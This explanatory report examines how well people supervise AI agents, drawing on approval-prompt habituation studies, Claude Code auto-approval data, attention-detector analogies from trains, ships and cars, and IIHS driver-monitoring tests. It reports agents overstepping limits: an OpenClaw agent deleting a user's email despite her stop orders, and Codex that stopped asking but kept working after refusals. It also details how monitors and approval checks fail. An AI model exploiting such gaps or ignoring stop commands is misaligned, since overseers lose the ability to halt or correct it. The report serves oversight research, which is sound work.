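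Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62 per cent against 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded gaze with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a watch, but neither set of measures reliably distinguished successes from failures.

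People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct result came in between. Only six people were in that second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Feedback was more clearly associated with success. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second round, while their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

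These participants had no deadline, and the code did nothing until they handed it over. Someone trying to interrupt a running agent would probably do worse, because they have to find the same kind of fault before the action takes effect. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more on a serious one.

### Seeing only what the agent looks at

A live view of the screen shows the page the agent has opened but little of what the agent has passed over. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites that each contained one dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users into a choice against their interests, such as an already ticked box that agrees to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing the other eight.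 Participants could pause the recording. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

In Tang and colleagues' table, the share of people who avoided the dark pattern was higher when people supervised the agent in ten of the 16 tasks, the same in four (where everyone avoided it either way) and lower in two. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked settings, where the share rose from 33 to 80 per cent. On a site that misled people into registering an account, it fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Tang and colleagues write that supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks, but their table shows this in only ten.

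Operator was also partly responsible for these results. In the researchers' earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those 11 tasks, at least 90 per cent of supervised attempts avoided the manipulation. In the other five, the figure ranged from 25 to 82 per cent, although in four of them it was still higher than for people working alone. The experiment therefore shows that a person with a fairly cautious agent often does better than a person alone, but not how much the person added to the agent.

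Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This was sensible in an experiment where nobody needed the goods, but a user at home would then have to do the shopping herself.

Watching the agent also narrowed what people noticed, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern 66 per cent of the time when supervising the agent and 59 per cent when working alone. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one of them said. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed things because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A user who watches her mailbox agent archive newsletters can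 similarly overlook the lawyer's message that the agent never opened, because nothing on the display draws her attention to it.

### Whether experienced users still watch

Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 covers people who chose for themselves how closely to supervise. New users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without manual approval, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions behind them. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

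Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to some form of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same finding less favorably, in a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption.

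The rise could occur even if nobody became more watchful. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, but once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt it. Suppose that people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. With 20 per cent of sessions on auto-approval, the overall rate is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1, or 5 per cent. With 40 per cent, it is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1, or 9 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that greater use of auto-approval could produce the whole increase without any change in how people behave in either kind of session. Users still have to monitor the agent to interrupt it, but they needn't have become better at monitoring.

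Users' reasons for interrupting an agent are mixed evidence that they were following its work. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the user had been following the work. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice a stuck agent without reading its trace. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their minds about the task (5 per cent). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented one.

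Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because the count can fall when the agent improves and rise when the work gets harder, it is a weak measure of how closely anyone is watching.

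The length of turns matters too. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which many users can sit through. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In Mackworth's experiment, detection had already fallen after half an hour. An interruption rate averaged over all turns mostly reflects the short ones, so it doesn't show whether anyone is still at the desk in minute 40. Even short turns leave little time for understanding. The participants who judged finished traces needed nearly four minutes for each, so a user trying to understand comparable work would often still be reading when the agent had finished.

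Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. In the experiment with silent faults, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many faults participants fixed, but with 36 participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent. These results suggest that knowledge of the subject helps more than experience with the tool.

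The usage data therefore support the claim that many experienced users pay attention at least part of the time, which is weaker than Anthropic's claim. Anthropic uses its reading to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Such rules may well be a bad idea, but the alternative works only if people stop dangerous actions in time, and the number of interruptions doesn't include the dangerous actions that nobody interrupted. Researchers could measure how many users stop the agent in time by planting faults in auto-approved sessions. This measurement has become more important since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that users on several plans no longer start with manual review.

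### Getting the stop order through

Summer Yue saw her OpenClaw agent deleting her email while there was still time to stop it, but her stop orders had no effect. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, and Krebs on Security (2026) both base their accounts on her posts. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

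The screenshot that Willison reposted shows the agent's commands arriving in the same chat as Yue's replies. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent to explain what it was doing. An agent can go on deleting while its user waits for an explanation, so a user who has a working pause button should press it before asking.

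According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a pre-release version of the software numbered for 24 February added "stop openclaw", "stop agent", "please stop" and similar phrases to those that halt the agent, along with equivalents in other languages. The developers also made the software accept these phrases with punctuation at the end, and gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The entry doesn't mention Yue, but it suggests that earlier versions hadn't recognised her words as a command.

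The developers still require the stop phrase to be the whole message, which keeps the agent from halting whenever someone writes "stop sending me the weekly report". But "Stop openclaw, you're deleting my contracts" probably wouldn't stop it, and a frightened person may well write something like that. A separate stop button avoids the problem because the software doesn't have to interpret any words.

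Even a recognised stop command may not end everything the agent has started. If the command only keeps the harness from carrying out the next tool call, a script that is already running can go on deleting messages until the harness ends that process too. If the agent has handed the job to the email provider's server, the user may have to cancel it there. She can also withdraw the agent's access to her account, which blocks further requests even if the agent is out of control. None of these measures restores messages the agent has already deleted.

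A user can test her stop command before she needs it. She can give the agent a long, harmless job, such as renaming copies of old files, then walk away from her desk and try to stop it from her phone. She should check that the files have stopped changing, because the model can reply "stopped" while the agent is still running. She can also measure how long stopping takes. If it takes three minutes, an agent that deletes ten messages a second will delete another 1,800 after she decides to stop it.

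## Approval requests and what repetition does to them

When an agent stops to ask for approval, its supervisor doesn't have to rush to intervene while it is running. But her answer protects her only if she reads the request and can tell from it what the agent is about to do. People read less carefully as they receive more requests, and some requests contain little useful information even for someone who reads every word.

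### One request from start to finish

Suppose the mailbox agent decides to clear out old mail. It writes a small Python program, tidy.py, that will delete 4,000 messages, and then makes a tool call to run it. The harness checks the call against the user's permission rules and asks her only if no rule already allows or forbids it. But she may have answered a harmless request last month with "yes, and don't ask again", which saved a rule allowing every Python program. The harness would then run tidy.py immediately, without asking her.

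If she has no such rule, a prompt appears with the description "Run the cleanup script" and the command "python3 tidy.py". The prompt doesn't show the deletions, which are inside the program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which "python3 setup.py" looks routine but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

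The user is busy with a report, so she looks at the first few words. This is common. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. (The answers overlap slightly.)

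If she refuses, this command won't run, but the deletion may still happen because the agent may look for another way to reach its goal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

If the supervisor approves a command, the harness runs it, and the command may do things she could not have learned from the prompt, however carefully she read it. Zhong and colleagues describe a programmer who approves "cargo build", a standard command for compiling a program. If the project relies on a malicious package, the package's build script can read her private login key and change her computer's settings.

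### How people respond to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss rare signals during a long watch. A habituated user may click on an approval request right in front of her without taking it in.

Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covered more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious sites and a tenth of Firefox's. They clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and a third of Firefox's. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design and frequency both plausibly affect what they do. App permissions did worse. In a 2012 study of Android phones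 by Felt and colleagues, only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In a separate survey, 3 per cent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so more attention alone would not have helped much.

Brain imaging suggests that habituation starts very early. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that. It fell less when the warning changed its appearance. Some of the same researchers later followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. A developer could vary approval requests in the same way,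 but even a user who reads "python3 tidy.py" closely can't tell from it what the script will delete.

People also respond less often to alarms that are usually false. Sendelbach and Funk wrote in 2013 that 72 to 99 per cent of clinical alarms are false, and that hospital staff become desensitised to them. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. Approval requests are an extreme case, since only 2 of the agent's 1,000 actions in the earlier example are dangerous. A user who refused requests at that rate without reading them would have a 1 in 500 chance of refusing any particular dangerous action.

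For AI agents, the longest record comes from code review. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone reviews before it is added to the main version. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

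Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they didn't measure code quality. Two of their other findings do support habituation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved over the year. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

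### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous.

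The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts and allows or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands in each of the two categories where tester and classifier disagreed. The numbers where they agreed are calculated by subtraction.

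| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have blocked 943 commands in this experiment, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed, which is where a second reviewer would have been most useful.

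Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and at that pace a user would reach 50 prompts in just over eight minutes.

Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had seen many requests. They may have brought habits from years of clicking through other software's prompts, but starting a new session each morning would not have made them good reviewers.

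### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

Anthropic sells the product it tested and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers have to take Anthropic's word that they were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, which makes the catch rate hard to interpret.

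The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of a database. They may have guessed that the environment was disposable, in which case approving was less foolish than it looks. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

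Replacing the text made the prompt unrelated to the agent's work. This probably made the danger easier to spot for anyone following the task, since a real agent tends to reach a harmful command through steps that make it look reasonable. The mismatch may also have helped the classifier, which checks whether actions fit the user's request. Neither result applies directly to mistakes that arise from the task itself.

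Another problem with the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is that it compares different people at different points, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Someone who has already answered 50 prompts may be a fast clicker who would have missed the command at any point. Randomly placing the dangerous prompt within sessions of equal length would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position.

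The experiment also can't distinguish testers who didn't read a command from those who read it and missed the danger. If testers recognised 80 per cent of the dangerous commands they read, they must have read about 17 per cent of all the dangerous commands. If they recognised only 30 per cent, they must have read about 45 per cent. Developers should try to get people to read the commands in the first case and write better prompts in the second.

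All this means the exact figures may not hold for an engineer guarding her own systems, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). That advice makes sense if a person who knows the system and has something to lose reviews far better than the hired testers did, but nobody has yet shown this for approval prompts.

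### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic infers that many users click through reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users were inattentive. If 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and the rest are acceptable, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8 per cent of requests. The actual users refused more than 0.2 per cent, perhaps because they wanted the agent to take a different approach. Inferring inattention from an approval rate also requires an estimate of how many requests deserved a refusal.

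Anthropic also points to plans. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual permission requests. It's tempting to conclude that people read plans and don't read prompts. But a plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to send it back. If a plan has 16 steps and a user objects to each with a probability of 3 per cent, independently of the others, she rejects the plan with probability

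1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

This matches the observed figure without assuming any difference in care, so the two rates could differ this much without any fatigue. It doesn't show that people read plans and prompts equally well, because real steps aren't independent and 16 is a convenient choice.

Self-reports are better evidence of inattention. Salerno and colleagues found that 33.6 per cent of their respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring".

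*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing an agent's code appears to be a separate habit from reviewing its actions, and code review may not reveal a deleted file or a leaked password.

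Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference persisted when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the result. Still, companies shouldn't expect much from sending staff another security bulletin.

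### How users end up with permissive settings

A user who is tired of approval prompts can set the harness to skip them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

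Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear what the last two figures are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything; if they are shares of only those with a rule, about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

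Broad rules can be sensible. A developer who runs an agent in an isolated copy of her project may have decided, after some thought, that nothing in it is worth protecting. But a saved rule doesn't record her reasons, and it may still apply when she starts more delicate work. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may just have been tired or close to a deadline.

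Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or were able to do so. They counted user review as a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't give enough information (some reports involved both). One person switched off delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could remove duplicate files. It later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

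These counts don't measure how often auto-approval leads to harm, because people who auto-approve without trouble don't file reports. In 83 of the 290 reports, someone had found a flaw but not shown that it could do damage. The researchers also counted model mistakes as a factor in 168 reports and harness failures in 218, so tired users don't explain the whole collection. The reports are more useful for showing how users come to remove a protection they will need later. Restrictive settings block ordinary work, and users answer the resulting prompts until they have had enough and turn the protection off.

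The requests themselves encourage this. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error message if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and searches the file for the result. The prompt also offers to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who accepts this offer gives standing permission for a whole family of edits when she only wanted to change one word, and she may well accept because the script is unreadable.

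Wang and colleagues, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information for deciding whether to approve it. Products offer richer displays, such as a before-and-after comparison, mainly when the agent edits a file or presents a plan.

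### Asking less and showing more

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to stop asking users to approve harmless actions. If Anthropic's figures reflect a real decline in the share of dangerous commands users catch, a user who sees 10 prompts instead of 100 should stay near the early rate of about 17 per cent. On its own, then, this remedy would still let users approve more than four in five dangerous commands.

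*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also has discouraging results. In its simulation, participants supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. In one version, they decided on every action. In another, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. In a third, participants wrote four standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. Participants had also set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day.

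If people approve overreach even while looking at it, the request may need to describe the result instead of the command. For the mailbox, it would show the number of messages to be deleted and the important senders instead of "python3 tidy.py". Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action and how. An action may look harmless until the user sees what came before it, as when an agent reads a confidential contract and then emails a summary to an outside address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links the new action to the relevant earlier ones and states their combined consequence.

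If the model describes a command's consequences in the approval prompt, the description can contain the same mistakes as the agent's log. YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this by letting the command run and recording what it does. It holds every change to the user's files in a temporary layer and lists the files that the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted. The changes reach the real files only if the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer interactions with them. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could reject it.

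A user may still not reject it, because a long list of changed files can be as tedious to review as a run of prompts. Wu and colleagues' survey is somewhat encouraging, because developers who inspected before-and-after comparisons of code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, though these developers may simply be more careful people. A temporary layer also cannot take back a sent email or undo the disclosure of a password to an agent's operator. YoloFS therefore requests approval before an agent reads a sensitive file, and names the file in the request.

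Another way to ask less is to have the user approve a plan once, instead of every step. A plan states in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the 39 per cent rejection rate shows that users do reject some plans, whatever their reasons. But approving "remove old newsletters" doesn't make the agent's program do only that. The harness would have to judge whether each later action fits the plan, which is difficult, and ask again when it doesn't. Long tasks may need more than one approval anyway. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, though this preference doesn't show whether they would have caught the mistake.

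### Testing whether the reviewer still reads

For most of these remedies, nobody has measured how often people catch wrong actions in their own jobs, which would settle whether the remedies work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by planting wrong actions among the real ones, as in the earlier example of the 20 planted dangers. This resembles Anthropic's test with hired testers, but it would be repeated and take place during reviewers' real work. The reviewers would know the task and have their own systems to protect, which answers two of the main objections to the 13.6 per cent figure.

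Hsu and colleagues grade agents by how much they do alone, and one grade requires a person to approve every material action. A bank could claim that grade only if its logs showed that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs showed that reviewers approved by reflex, the agent would move to a grade with more autonomy, even if its settings still required those approvals. The principle is sound, but it is still a proposal without results.

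Logs take less work to collect than planted tests but are easier to misread. People read about four words a second, so a reviewer who approves a 40-word request after one second hasn't read all of it. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request carefully. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, presumably because the requests sat in a queue, while reviewers wrote fewer comments.

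It also takes many planted tests to measure a catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted requests has a measured catch rate of 15 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. That is enough to show that she doesn't catch bad requests reliably, but too little to show whether a new prompt design helped. A company that pooled 20 tests from each of 50 reviewers could estimate their average to within two or three points. The company should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a reviewer who knows about the tests can pass them all by refusing everything that looks unfamiliar. If she does, her colleagues will soon ask for the prompts to be switched off.

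## Detecting whether the supervisor is present and attentive

Planted requests can show over several weeks whether a reviewer still reads requests, but they can't detect that a mailbox agent's user left her desk two minutes ago. That requires a continuous measurement, such as pressure on a pedal or the direction of someone's eyes. Sensors measure attention only indirectly, by detecting things that attentive people usually do, and inattentive people can often do the same things.

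### What each detector measures

Railways and shipping lines dealt with this problem long before anyone supervised software, and carmakers have since tried many kinds of sensor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, grades the safeguards on partial driving automation, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. The table's alert times for a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes come from the IIHS test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024).

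| Detector | What it measures | Threshold and warnings | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held pedal (trains) | Pressure from the driver's foot | The train brakes soon after the pedal rises | A weight or a slumped leg keeps the pedal down |
| Timed button (ships) | A press on the bridge | A light after 3 to 12 minutes; an alarm on the bridge 15 seconds later; an alarm near the master or backup officer after another 15 | The officer presses it without looking out |
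| Steering-wheel sensor | Turning force from the hands | A message after a short time without force, then alarms | A light but attentive grip fails; a weight on the wheel passes |
| Recent input or visible window (software) | Key presses, mouse movements, or whether the page is in front | The agent pauses after a period without input, or when the user leaves the page | A quiet reader fails; someone who clicks without reading passes |
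| Camera on head and eyes | Where the driver faces and looks | For the top grade, two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or slowing within 20 | The eyes face the road while the mind is elsewhere; a covered camera sees nothing |
| Camera on eyelids | How long or how often the eyes close | An alert after a closure of a few seconds, or when the eyes are mostly shut for much of a minute | A distracted person with open eyes passes |

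A pedal that the driver must hold down will stop the train if he collapses and releases it, but not if his leg keeps it pressed. Timed devices deal with this by requiring the driver to move the pedal periodically. On German trains, he must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he forgets, a light comes on, a horn sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes engage 2.5 seconds after that.

American rules for locomotives base the time between checks on the train's speed. The interval in seconds is roughly 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. In both cases, the train covers about two-thirds of a mile between checks. The developer of an agent could similarly set the interval by how much the agent can do before the next check.

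The International Maritime Organization's standard for bridge alarms lets the officer reset the alarm only from places on the bridge with a proper view of the sea. The officer must therefore be on the bridge to reset it, though he can still do so without looking out. A software version would put the "still here" button beside the agent's next action, not in a phone notification that the user can dismiss while away from their desk.

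### How long an absence can go unnoticed

Suppose that a system checks for the supervisor at a fixed interval I and gives her a response window W to answer, including any warnings. If she leaves just after answering one check, the next comes I later and runs out W after that. The longest time her absence can go unnoticed is therefore

T = I + W

If the supervisor leaves at a random moment between checks, the average delay before the system detects her absence is I/2 + W, where I is the interval between checks and W is the time allowed for a response. A ship's alarm with a 12-minute interval can take 12 and a half minutes to alert anyone outside the bridge.

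If the mailbox agent checks for the user every five minutes and gives her one minute to answer, she can be absent for six minutes before it pauses. At ten deletions a second, it can delete 3,600 of the 4,000 messages in that time. To cap the loss at 100 messages, the interval and the answer window could total only ten seconds. If she had four seconds to answer, a prompt would have to appear every six seconds, or 4,800 times in an eight-hour day. No presence check can protect her from an action that fast, so the harness has to hold the deletion until she approves it.

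A check can also miss a short absence altogether. It catches her only if she stays away for the whole response window. For an absence of length L that starts at a random moment, the chance of that is

P(absence detected) = (L − W) ÷ I

as long as L lies between W and I + W. With the same settings, a four-minute coffee break has a (4 − 1) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent, chance of detection. In the other 40 per cent of cases the agent carries on throughout, and the log shows that she answered every check.

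Software can avoid most of these presence checks by timing them from the user's last key press or mouse movement, so someone who is typing never sees one. But a person who is reading the agent's trace closely may not touch the keyboard for minutes, and the software then counts her as absent. A developer can lengthen the timer to avoid interrupting her, but real absences then go unnoticed for longer.

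### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

Driver monitoring in cars can also mistake quiet but attentive people for inattentive ones. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel, and a relaxed hand may apply too little. In one of the two studies in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system relied entirely on a torque sensor at the time. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings.

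Besides raising those false alarms, the sensor can miss inattentive drivers. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or attach a weight to the wheel instead. IIHS tests for this by strapping an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the wheel while the driver holds a foam block the size of a smartphone. To pass, the car has to start warning within 15 seconds that the driver's hands are off the wheel.

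A camera check is harder to pass because the driver has to point his face or eyes in the right direction. IIHS tests head tracking and eye tracking separately. In one test, the driver keeps his head up but looks down at the centre of the wheel, which a system that tracks only the head will miss. In other tests, testers cover the camera with black foil or the driver's face with cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap. A car gets no credit for tracking eyes or head if its automation keeps working without a warning while the camera is blocked. Software that relies on a webcam would need the same rule, since people often put tape over the lens on office laptops.

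IIHS applied these tests to 14 systems and published the first results in March 2024. The table in *Partial automation safeguards* rates driver monitoring as good in none, acceptable in two, marginal in four and poor in eight. Attention reminders did better, with four good ratings. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS president David Harkey was encouraged that in each category "at least one system performed well". That overstates the results for driver monitoring, where the highest rating was acceptable.

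The overall grades reflect driver monitoring less than they appear to. Eleven systems were rated poor overall, including both of Ford's, although these had the best monitoring ratings and good reminders. Most of Ford's demerits came from safety features, a category that includes whether the automation runs with the seat belt undone. IIHS rates a system poor overall if it gets more than 49 demerits, and it gives 50 for poor safety features but 30 for poor driver monitoring.

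### The Tesla recall and the European rules

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

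The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a review of the remedy in April 2024 because updated cars had continued to crash and its first tests of them had raised concerns. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The remedy could prevent many crashes without preventing all of them, so the continued crashes don't prove that it failed. The objection to the opt-in is stronger, because the drivers who most dislike being checked are the most likely to leave the checks off. The IIHS ratings don't show whether the remedy worked, because both Tesla systems in them ran software from before the recall.

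European rules rely more on watching the driver's eyes. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance of this kind and requires the system to detect when the driver has disengaged physically or visually. Since July 2026, European Union law has also required a distraction warning in every new car, whether or not the car can steer itself. The warning must come once the driver has looked away for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also tests whether cars detect repeated short glances away from the road and drowsiness, and gave driver monitoring more weight in its 2026 scheme.

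These limits are much tighter than the ten seconds that IIHS allows for a good rating. At IIHS's test-track speed of 45 mph, a car travels about 200 metres in that time. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) reports that even two seconds of looking away doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. But a two-second alarm would sound whenever a driver checked a mirror and then the speedometer, and people soon learn to ignore alarms that sound so often.

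### What reminders changed in drivers

The 14 Tesla drivers quickly learned to answer their reminders. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, and only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated. The escalation rate fell by 64 per cent from the first week to the fourth.

The rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent over the same period, but a manufacturer that recorded only escalations would miss this and report a great improvement. Drivers also spent more of the time around each alert doing other things, looking away from the road or keeping both hands off the wheel. After an alert ended, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner than they had at first. They seem to have used the reminder as a timer, doing something else until it appeared and then nudging the wheel.

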